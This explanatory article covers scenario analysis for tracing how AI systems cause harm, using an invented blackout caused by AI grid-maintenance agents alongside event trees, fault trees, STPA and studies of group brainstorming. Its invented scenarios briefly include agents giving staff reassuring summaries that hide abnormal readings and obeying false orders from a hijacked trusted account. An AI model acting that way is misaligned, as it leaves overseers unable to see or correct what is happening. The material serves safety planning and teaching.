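# Scenario analysis of routes to AI harm in training and group exercises

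## What a scenario of AI harm is and how an exercise produces one

Scenario analysis is a way of studying risk in which people describe, step by step, how a future event could come about. Organisations often use it for long-term and emergency planning. Researchers and teachers now also apply it to artificial intelligence by asking participants to trace how an AI system could cause harm. Participants work alone, in groups, or first alone and then together, in settings such as safety courses, expert workshops and role-play.

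A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to an outcome. The route to harm is the causal chain inside the scenario, from an AI system's behaviour or use to a specific harm. A scenario usually includes other details too, such as the weather, a company's budget or which staff are on holiday, but the route explains why the harm occurs.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

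R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. They objected to the common shorthand "probability times consequence", because multiplication treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same thing.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to someone on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. In scenario exercises, a barrier is a human or technical safeguard that could stop a route to harm at a given step. Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness itself as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner faces less risk than one who doesn't. This is probably the simplest argument for running scenario exercises, though awareness reduces risk only if people act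 on it.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply these terms to AI. They use "scenario building" to mean laying out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. The hazard is often something a model can do or tends to do, according to the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities therefore measures a hazard, but not how likely harm is or how much damage would result. Touzet and colleagues criticise much current work for stopping at such measurements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concedes that the line between a hazard and the other causes in a chain is partly a matter of choice. It counts model capabilities as the hazards where it can, because the same capability can serve good and bad ends.

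### An invented example: four routes to a blackout

The following case is invented. A company runs a region's power grid and has handed much of the maintenance to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The agents schedule repairs, adjust equipment and install software updates. Four people are each asked to describe how this arrangement could lead to a blackout lasting several days.

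- The grid engineer writes that the agents keep postponing work on equipment whose sensor readings look healthy, and that wear builds up on two power lines that back each other up. In a heat wave one line fails, the other fails under the extra load, and the few repair crews that the company still employs need days to restore supply.
- The software developer has one agent install a faulty update, after which the other agents, which all run on the same model, accept the odd readings as normal and install it too. Staff find the fault within an hour, but the tool for undoing updates depends on the same agents.
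- The regulator starts from a rule that a person must approve every major change, and supposes that approval has become a formality because the agents propose hundreds of changes a day. A bad change goes through, and the company no longer employs anyone who has practised restarting the grid by hand.
- The security analyst describes an outsider who gains control of an account that the agents trust and sends them false maintenance orders. The orders resemble ordinary work, so nobody notices until the power goes off, and then nobody knows which of the agents' records to believe.

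All four routes end in the same harm but differ in almost everything else. Only the security analyst's route involves an adversary (Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modeling" for such routes). In the engineer's route, the agents never malfunction in a way a programmer would recognise as a bug.

### The parts of a scenario

Touzet and colleagues list what a well-formed scenario should contain: the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the places where existing barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm. The intermediate events include what both people and machines do. Here is the engineer's route again, with its gaps filled in.

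| Part | What the writer has to state | The grid engineer's route |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating hazard | Where the danger comes from | The agents judge equipment by sensor data and put off work on anything that looks healthy |
| Preconditions | What must already be true | The company has cut its repair crews; two ageing lines back each other up |
| Intermediate events | What happens, in causal order | Wear builds up on both lines; a heat wave raises demand; one line fails |
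| Barriers | What could stop the chain, and whether it does | A yearly inspection misses the wear; the second line fails under the extra load |
| Final harm | Who suffers what, and for how long | The region has no power for four days |

The barriers deserve the most care. A story that jumps from "the agents make a mistake" to "the lights go out" omits every reason why nobody caught the mistake, and those reasons are the things that the company could change. A barrier is also the point at which the story could have gone differently. Touzet and colleagues give an example that ends, as it happens, in a power failure: a developer releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages, without sufficient safeguards. Does someone adapt it for attacks? Do existing defences detect the new method? Does the attack compromise critical infrastructure? Each question has a yes and a no, and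 the endings run from a minor disruption to a widespread failure of the grid. A single scenario is one path through those answers. (Drawing all the paths at once produces an event tree, one of several techniques that engineers have for this work.)

Building a scenario doesn't require numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps the step-by-step progress of each risk as a flowchart that is not meant to show the size of the risk. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building together with an estimate of how likely and how severe each scenario is, and they argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. In the notation of Kaplan and Garrick, an exercise that ends with written scenarios and no probabilities has produced pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) instead of triplets, and they call such a set of pairs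 the hazard. A typical scenario exercise therefore answers two of their three questions but not how likely each scenario is, so its output is not an estimate of risk.

### Scenarios, forecasts and lists

A scenario describes how an outcome would come about, whereas a forecast states how likely it is or when it will arrive. A person can write a scenario without believing it will happen. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare this approach with defence planning, where planners may argue about the probability of a crisis over Taiwan but prepare for it without waiting for agreement. They ask whether the scenario is plausible, consequential and in need of preparation. The research group Convergence Analysis gives a similar motive in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk"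 is short for existential risk), arguing that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions, so strategists need something to use alongside them. Having several scenarios helps because the purpose, according to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), is to identify a range of possible futures.

Scenarios are poor predictions. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other industries, report little evidence that the scenarios organisations develop in this way occur, and they warn against relying on them as predictions. Each detail that makes a scenario more useful to an engineer also makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 percent.

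Some exercises deliberately blur the distinction. In the workshop template *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, the organisers give participants 75 minutes to describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and what follows. They define AGI as a system as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. They ask for a "genuine best guess" in as much concrete detail as possible. They admit that any forecast so specific will be inaccurate, but they want the detail because, in their experience, it brings out interesting disagreements. Such a scenario is a forecast told as a story, so a reader can fairly judge it by what later happens. The engineer's blackout scenario shouldn't be judged that way, because it is successful if the company reads it, inspects the two lines and never has the blackout.

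Unlike a scenario, a list of risks such as "cyberattack, faulty update, operator error" names dangers without explaining them. The strength of a list is its breadth. Koessler and Schuett describe typologies and taxonomies of risk whose categories should not overlap and should together cover everything relevant, so an empty category points to something people have missed. A scenario covers one route in depth but gives its author no hint of the others.

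The word "scenario" also has a wider use, which can cause confusion. In the procedure that Koessler and Schuett describe, participants first imagine a scenario that describes a future environment but no harm, for instance how competitive the AGI market will be in two years. They then discuss which risks that environment creates or worsens.

### The stages of an exercise

Formats vary a good deal, but a full exercise has five stages: a prompt, silent individual work, exchange, convergence and review.

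The prompt specifies the starting condition and what participants should produce. It also determines what they leave out. The four people in the grid example had a prompt about a long blackout, so none of them wrote about agents that slowly overcharge customers, however likely that may be.

In the silent stage, each person writes a scenario alone, called an individual scenario, before any discussion. This puts each view on paper before anyone has heard the others. Writing the scenario is also useful to the writer. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a workshop on the path to artificial superintelligence (ASI, a system far better than the best humans). Its organisers hoped that writing would show people that an abstract view of theirs is hard to make concrete, that two of their views don't fit together, or that some neglected sub-question matters more than they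 thought.

Participants then read or explain each other's scenarios and look for the point where they diverge. In a typical version, from the *Template Session Plan* (2024) of BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, participants write for five minutes about how failures of complex software might carry over to future AI, discuss the differences between their answers in pairs for nine minutes, and then talk as a whole group for twelve. The ASI workshop used a more precise method. Readers in groups of three asked themselves when they would expect ASI if they saw another person's scenario come true up to a certain stage. Two people who give different answers have found a disagreement about what follows from the same events.

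Convergence is the step in which a group reduces several scenarios or views to one. The group may pick the best candidate, merge several or take a vote, and the result is the shared scenario. The term "group scenario" is broader and covers any scenario that people produce together, whether or not they had earlier versions to compare. Convergence has a practical purpose, because a company that wants to rehearse its response to a blackout, for example, must first agree on one blackout scenario.

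Many exercises skip this stage. BlueDot Impact's session on software failures ends with each person writing down one takeaway, and the group doesn't settle on a common answer. In the ASI workshop, participants revised scenarios after discussion but seem to have kept separate ones, since six people later agreed to publish theirs. Agreement is therefore optional, and organisers need a reason to include it.

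The exercise ends with a review, in which participants record what they learned and where they changed their minds, and comment on the format. If a group has converged, the review is also its last chance to notice a good route that it dropped earlier.

### Writing a scenario and responding to one

Participants invent the events in the blackout example and the ASI workshop, but in other exercises the organisers do. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to an unfolding fictional situation. BlueDot Impact's course plan includes a small one, "Transformative AI arrives… tomorrow!", in which the participants are the only outsiders who know that a secretive company will release a very powerful AI system in 24 hours. They think alone for eight minutes and then have twelve minutes to agree on a plan. The facilitator then reveals "breaking news" that world leaders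 took the group's warning seriously but could not act in time, and that North Korea has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and is using them for blackmail. A second round follows, with five minutes alone and twelve together.

The two kinds of exercise yield different evidence. The role-play can show which barriers people choose under pressure and whether a group can settle on a plan in twelve minutes, but not whether anyone in the room would have thought of stolen weights, because the organisers had already done so. The news is also written as if the group chose to warn world leaders, whatever it actually decided. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course falls between the two kinds. In its unit on "Pathways to Harm", participants map the threat landscape and set priorities among threats, and the course then offers four ready-made topics, one of them the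 collapse of critical infrastructure.

### What the evidence has to settle

Individual and group scenarios can be compared by coverage, the share of the relevant risks that a person, a group or a method finds. For the grid, one way to use four people is to have each list risks separately, then combine the lists and remove duplicates without any discussion. This produces a pooled list. The other way is to have them work as an interacting group, who generate ideas by talking together. The pooled list contains four routes. The interacting group might find a fifth that none of them would have written alone, for example that the outsider's false orders get through because human approval has become a formality. But it might also spend the whole hour on whichever route someone mentioned first.

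People with different jobs will probably find different routes. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer, giving the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Their paper also shows why coverage is hard to measure. A critic of nuclear risk studies had complained that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and every analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed an extra category, with its own probability, for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. This makes the list logically complete but doesn't identify the scenarios in that category. A study of coverage can therefore only count risks against some reference list, so the quality of that list limits the quality of the result.

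Suppose the four converge on the security analyst's route as their shared scenario. The engineer can correct the physics and the regulator can add the approval step, so the route may well become more accurate than any of the four originals. The company also gets something definite to prepare for. But the document no longer includes the worn lines, the faulty update or the lost skill of restarting by hand, and these are lost unless someone kept the first drafts. The four may also leave more convinced that the threat is an outside attacker, although they have learned nothing new about how likely such an attack is.

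## Techniques for tracing a route from an AI system to a harm

The four people in the grid example had a prompt but no method. Safety engineers usually have a technique that sets where an analyst starts and which question to ask next. Most are either forward techniques, which start from an event or a state of the world and trace what could follow, or backward techniques, which start from the harm and trace how it could have come about.

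### Working forward from a cause

Scenario analysis, as companies use it for planning, often begins with driving forces, the few trends or events likely to matter most. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a textbook case from the energy industry that combines two of them: whether natural gas development goes well or badly, and whether the government directs the industry or leaves it alone. This produces a matrix of four futures, and participants examine each for risks. The grid company could do the same with its repair crews (kept or cut) and its AI suppliers (one or several). The software developer's route belongs in the future with one supplier and few crews, but participants would also have to consider the other three. The technique offers no guidance on which forces to choose, so the results depend heavily on who takes part.

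The futures wheel is a looser technique. A group writes one change in the middle of a sheet, draws a ring of direct consequences around it, and then adds a second ring with the consequences of those. Researchers have tried it in workshops on AI harms. If the change is "AI agents take over grid maintenance", the first ring might include "the company needs fewer repair crews" and the second "the local college closes its course for line workers". People easily overlook the consequences in the outer ring. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same point about AI risk in general, with the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, which in turn causes political instability. The wheel has no place for barriers or probabilities, so it suits the start of an inquiry better than the end.

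An event tree is stricter, because it follows every answer to a series of yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a safeguard holds. For the software developer's route, the series starts when one agent installs the faulty update. The questions, with the table's probability of "yes" in brackets, are whether the other agents accept the odd readings as normal and install it too (0.5); whether this brings down the regional grid (0.4); whether the undo tool, which depends on the same agents, fails (0.6); and whether a restart by hand takes several days (0.3). The figures are invented, and each assumes that every earlier answer was yes.

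| What happens after the faulty update | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agents reject it | 0.5 | 0.500 | One site has a fault |
| They install it, but the grid stays up | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.300 | Many sites need repair |
| The grid goes down, but the undo tool works | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.080 | Blackout of an hour or two |
| The undo tool fails, but staff restart the grid quickly by hand | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.084 | Blackout of a day |
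| The undo tool fails and the manual restart is slow | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.036 | Blackout of several days |

The developer wrote only the last row. The tree adds the four endings in which something stopped the chain, which together account for about 96 percent of cases. The company can also use the tree to compare repairs. For example, an undo tool that worked independently of the agents and failed one time in ten would cut the last figure from 0.036 to 0.006.

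### The arithmetic of a chain

The calculation in the last row follows the general rule for a sequence of steps A, B, C and D:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036.

The vertical bar means "given that", and ignoring the condition after it can make the estimate badly wrong. On an ordinary day the undo tool might fail once in a hundred attempts. Using 0.01 instead of 0.6 would give 0.0006, which is sixty times too low, because the tool tends to fail on the days when the company needs it. Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence between steps. The 0.036 is the chance per faulty update, so the yearly risk also depends on how many faulty updates arrive.

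Now suppose the developer explains the slow manual restart by adding that the company has dismissed the last employees who had practised it. If this is true in 80 percent of the cases where everything else happens, the longer story has a probability of 0.036 × 0.8, or about 0.029. An extra step can never raise the probability, because every blackout that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. Many readers would still find the longer story more believable.

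Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). It breaks the rule that P(A and B) ≤ P(A). They argued that people often judge probability by how well a description matches their idea of how things go, or by how easily they can imagine it, and that a combination of events can match better or be easier to imagine than one of the events alone.

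Professional forecasters make the same mistake. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a test that Tversky and Kahneman ran on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group rated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher probabilities. Each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the short version as "a suspension without an invasion". The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, much as the dismissals give a reason for the slow restart.

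This is a problem for scenario exercises, because the organisers ask for the kind of causal detail that makes a story seem likelier than it is. Counting cases helps, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the fallacy much less often when they think in frequencies. The mistake is hard to make when people are told that, out of 1,000 faulty updates, 36 end in a long blackout and about 29 of those 36 involve the dismissed employees.

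However, the arithmetic doesn't justify dismissing the harm, because the figure of 0.036 covers only one route. The chance of a long blackout includes every route to one, and most of those don't start with a faulty update.

### Working backward from the harm

The fishbone method is the simplest way to look for the other routes. The analyst writes the harm at the head of a drawing of a fish's skeleton, assigns a category of causes to each bone, and keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. A common set of categories is machinery, manpower, milieu, methods, management and money. In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett reproduce, a plane's tyre fails. The "machinery" bone leads to mismatched tyres, and then to somebody replacing an old tyre with a newer version. For the slow restart of the grid, the "money" bone would lead to staff cuts, which a software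 developer working alone might not have considered. An analyst who omits a category also misses the causes in it. Koessler and Schuett also warn that asking "why?" may only organize what people already know if they have thought hard about the subject before.

A fault tree adds logic. The harm is at the top, and below it the analyst places AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one cause is enough. A long blackout (T) requires that power goes off across the region (P), that the agents' recovery tools fail (R) and that the restart by hand is slow (H). Power can go off because a faulty update arrives (U) and the agents spread it widely enough to bring down the grid (S), or because a storm destroys the lines (W). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or",

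T = P ∧ R ∧ H, where P = (U ∧ S) ∨ W.

Two combinations, {U, S, R, H} and {W, R, H}, are therefore each enough to cause the harm, and neither would be enough if any element were removed. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, and Touzet and colleagues suggest using them to decide which routes to quantify and fix first.

The event tree could not have included the storm because it started from a faulty update. Slow manual restart appears in both sets, so practising manual restarts would help protect the region against both storms and faulty updates. The spread of the update and the failure of the recovery tools also have the same cause. All the agents run on one model, and if that model mistakes the odd readings for normal ones, the agents will spread the update and then find nothing to undo. If the analyst replaces S and R with this one misjudgement (M), the first set shrinks to {U, M, H},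 which means that three failures are enough to cause the harm, rather than the four the company had assumed. The event tree accounted for this dependence only within the figure of 0.6, where it was hard to see.

The fault tree does not show the order of events. If staff need an hour to find the fault, it matters whether the update spreads in forty minutes or a week, but an AND gate treats both cases alike. Engineers often join the two trees in a bow tie diagram, where causes lead into a central event from the left, consequences lead out to the right, and barriers are drawn on both sides. Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow tie as an easy place to start.

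All these diagrams assume that causes lead to effects in one direction, and the trees also assume that each event either happens or doesn't. Koessler and Schuett suspect that event trees and fault trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, in which technical, economic and political causes affect one another.

### Looking for inadequate control

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not assume that something has to break for harm to occur. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying theory in the early 2000s, after software had made accidents harder to explain as chains of failed parts. She treated safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and an accident as a failure to keep that system under control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis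 for AI Systems (PHASE). PHASE keeps STPA's four steps, which the faulty update can illustrate.

1. The analyst lists the losses, meaning violations of something that people value, and draws a boundary around what somebody can control. A hazard here is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, which is narrower than the usual meaning. For the grid, the loss is days without power and the hazard is that many sites run software nobody has checked. The weather lies outside the boundary.
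2. The analyst draws who or what controls what. Managers set rules for staff, staff supervise the agents and the agents operate the equipment. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Every controller, human or machine, has a way of making decisions and a picture of the thing it controls, called a process model.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or too short. For example, an agent installs the update at further sites while readings from the first site are abnormal, or staff don't order a halt.
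4. The analyst asks why each of these could happen. Staff might not order a halt because their only feedback is the agents' summaries, which describe everything as normal.

The story can be rewritten so that nothing in it is faulty. The update is correct and only changes the scale on which equipment reports its temperature. The sensors are accurate, the agents follow their instructions and the undo tool works as designed. But the agents misread the new scale and run the equipment too hot, while staff see only reassuring summaries. The event tree now has no faulty update to start from, and the fault tree has no failed part to put at the bottom. The control diagram still shows the weakness, even if nobody has thought of temperature scales, because the only line from the equipment to the staff runs through the agents.

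The control diagram gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the missing feedback line might matter. The method also takes a long time to learn and apply. According to Koessler and Schuett, its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but whether it has an advantage over established ones is contested, and it may find different causes rather than additional ones.

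Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems. One is a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. Another is an algorithm in Canada that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human in the loop. The third case covers text-to-image platforms, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos. To gather information, the lead author met two researchers on the insulin project every month for eight months, and conducted eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people for the image platforms. The analysis produced nine control diagrams, three for each system.

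The sepsis system is the clearest case of a hazard that inspecting the parts separately would miss. An audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could find nothing wrong, and a baby could still die because a clinician misreads the alert or trusts it too much. The model's role also depends on hospital policy. The alert is one piece of information among several if doctors are free to ignore it, but the software in effect controls doctors if the hospital requires them to act on the alert.

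Some of the unsafe control actions were malfunctions, such as a pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor design decisions, such as a badly chosen threshold for an image filter, or breakdowns in coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements shortly before a launch. A common cause was missing feedback between teams. People who build a model often use a dataset that another group collected for its own reasons, without the two groups ever speaking. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of cause they consider unique to AI, where retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The grid company would face this problem each time its supplier replaced the model behind the agents.

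These cases show that STPA can work on AI systems, but not that it finds more than other techniques would, because Rismani and colleagues did not run another technique on the same three systems. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues accept that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest that several analysts, chosen to differ from one another, do the work and compare their lists. This is close to the pooled list from the grid example, so even an elaborate technique leaves open how to combine different people's work.

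### Scenarios inside AI risk models

Engineers in older industries generally use these techniques together. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual combination, in which an event tree sets out the sequence after an initiating event and fault trees give the probability that each safeguard fails. This is the core of probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing.

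*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the classical method doesn't transfer easily to AI. The method is easier to apply to power infrastructure, the paper's example, because an analyst can diagram the generators, transformers and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the figures. Modern AI models have no comparable parts with known failure rates, and a model may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. The classical method therefore suits the imaginary grid company's electrical equipment but not its AI model.

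Their framework keeps the scenarios but changes how assessors find and rate them. Assessors look for hazards by working through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of action, which makes them less dependent on the dangers people usually cite. They trace pathways both forward and backward between the system and harms to society. They then assign each scenario a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. Estimates of 0.036 and 0.029 would fall in the same band. This seems right, because nobody could defend the difference between two such estimates for an event that has never happened.

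Touzet and colleagues are more willing to use finer numbers. Where data are missing, they would use a formal procedure to collect expert estimates, express each estimate as a range, and run thousands of simulated trials to see how the uncertainty carries through the chain. Either way, the numbers cover only the scenarios someone wrote down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps one scenario for each of six risks and acknowledges that other plausible ones are missing.

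### How much the choice of technique matters

Some of the most relevant experiments come from software security. STRIDE is a Microsoft method for finding threats in the design of a system before anyone builds it. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Analysts draw the system as a diagram of data flows, then examine either each element in isolation or each interaction between two elements. These two approaches differ, on a small scale, in the same way as looking for broken parts and looking at how parts work together.

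*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested the two STRIDE variants in a controlled experiment with 110 students in teams of about four. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated it with 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs. Most were new to this kind of analysis. Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned each pair to one variant, trained the students with videos and had them analyse a home monitoring system. The researchers marked each reported threat against a prepared list. A correct threat with a matching description counted as a true positive, and anything else as a false positive. Precision is the share of a team's reported threats that were correct.

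| Team average | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| False positives | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Neither study found a significant difference between the variants on any of these measures. The per-element teams had a small advantage in the original, but the other teams had it in the replication. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, which they defined as a gap of no more than 0.5 correct threats per hour or 5 percent in precision. The test did not show equivalence, and they concluded that the variants are not equivalent, but a failure to show equivalence does not establish that. With 22 teams, the experiment was probably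 too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

Results varied far more between teams than between variants. In both groups of the replication, the weakest team found no correct threats and the best found ten. One per-element team reported 63 false positives, and without it the average for that variant falls from 11.25 to about 6.5. Many false positives came from teams that only listed categories of threat without describing how the threat would occur, which counted as wrong under the marking rules. Students using either variant reported few threats of repudiation or elevation of privilege.

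The original experiment, however, found a significant difference in recall (coverage), which the replication didn't measure. The claim that the variants perform alike therefore holds for speed and precision but is weakest for recall, the measure that matters most here.

Mbaka and Tuma describe other comparisons with a similar pattern. In one, a visual method of risk assessment worked better than a textual one for identifying threats, but the two were statistically equivalent in a replication. Another compared two kinds of fault tree and found no clear difference in the quality of results, either among seven doctoral candidates or among eleven practitioners.

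Changing what people examine first may matter more. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared ordinary STRIDE with a version called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. According to an earlier report of the comparison (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), the techniques differ in order, with eSTRIDE considering risk at the start and STRIDE at the end. People who started with risk wrote detailed attack scenarios and argued about whether they were feasible. The others found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. With only two case studies, differences between the participants may have contributed to the result. Still, it makes sense, because people who consider early what would do the most harm have a reason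 to spend their time on those threats.

None of these experiments involved harms from AI, and none compared a forward technique with a backward one, or either with STPA. They do suggest that an organiser shouldn't spend long choosing between close variants of one technique. Switching between forward and backward techniques is probably a better use of the time. Koessler and Schuett advise using several techniques on the same problem. In the grid example, an event tree followed by a fault tree would have turned up the storm, the shared model and the value of practising a manual restart, none of which was in the developer's story.

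## Experiments on people working alone and in groups

When several people analyse the same power grid, somebody has to decide how to combine their work. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s by comparing people who talk together with people who work alone. Researchers have run similar studies on harms from AI, but the basic findings come from older experiments in which students discussed everyday problems or chose between candidates in an election.

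### Brainstorming and the cost of waiting

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He asked groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim a year later. They gave people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. The combined lists of four people who had worked alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the list from a group of four. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. People working alone produced more ideas between them in 18 of the experiments, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed the pattern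 in a 1991 meta-analysis.

Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Group members might leave the work to others because nobody can tell who contributed what (free riding). They might hold back ideas for fear of what others will think (evaluation apprehension). Or they might lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time (production blocking).

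To test free riding, they gave 48 schoolboys in Tübingen 15 minutes to suggest how relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers" could improve. Half expected the researchers to assess each person's performance, and half expected them to assess only the combined output of four people. The interacting groups averaged 32 different ideas under personal assessment and 24 under collective assessment, while the pooled lists of boys working alone averaged 84 and 65. Personal assessment helped, but groups that expected it still produced only half as many ideas as pooled individuals who expected collective assessment. The extra ideas were no worse on average, and the pooled lists contained more good ones (about 13 against 3 under personal assessment).

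Fear of judgement also reduced output. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, others believed that psychology classes would watch a recording, and the rest were unobserved. When the topic was how to increase economic growth, a goal that students tended to oppose, the unobserved students averaged 46 ideas, those with judges 29, and those who expected a student audience 24. Diehl and Stroebe had predicted a drop only for controversial topics like this one, but they also found it for harmless ones, such as how to improve television entertainment.

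However, this doesn't explain why groups do badly. If group members already censor themselves, adding judges should hurt people working alone more than it hurts groups. An experiment with 64 students showed no significant difference of this kind, but it had only two groups in each condition and could easily have missed one.

Workshops that seat newcomers beside specialists may have a related problem. Collaros and Anderson found in 1969 that people were least productive when they believed that every other member had experience of brainstorming groups. Diehl and Stroebe point out that these people may have held back because they thought their ideas were unnecessary, rather than because they feared embarrassment.

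The last experiment separated the effect of waiting to speak from the other effects of being in a group. Sixty students, in sets of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member was speaking, and could talk only when all the lights were off. Others had the same lights but could ignore them.

| Arrangement | Must members wait to speak? | Can they hear each other? | Different ideas per four people |
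|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms with intercom | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Each figure comes from only three sets of four people, but those who had to wait produced about half as many ideas, even when they didn't hear what the others said. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, because the face-to-face groups talked for only 73 percent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone holding on to one idea until the others finish doesn't develop the next.

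In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a review of three decades of this research, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) name production blocking as the major cause of the loss. Going round the room in a fixed order helps somewhat (Bouchard, 1972), but everyone except the speaker still has to wait. According to Stroebe and Diehl, even the most successful remedies had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. An organiser who wants a long list of risks therefore has good reason to start with silent writing.

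### Facts that only one person knows

Discussion after the silent stage should let people combine what they know, but it often fails to do so when the facts everyone knows favour one option and the full set of facts favours another. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. The remaining facts were neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members had the same two. These groups still had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members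 might know things they did not.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the other 38. Discussion often made members' choices worse. In the version that also hid most of B's faults from each member, support for B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent after. Members then remembered more of the winning option's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

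Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus split the early support between B and C in some groups, expecting disagreement to help, but A did no better in those groups.

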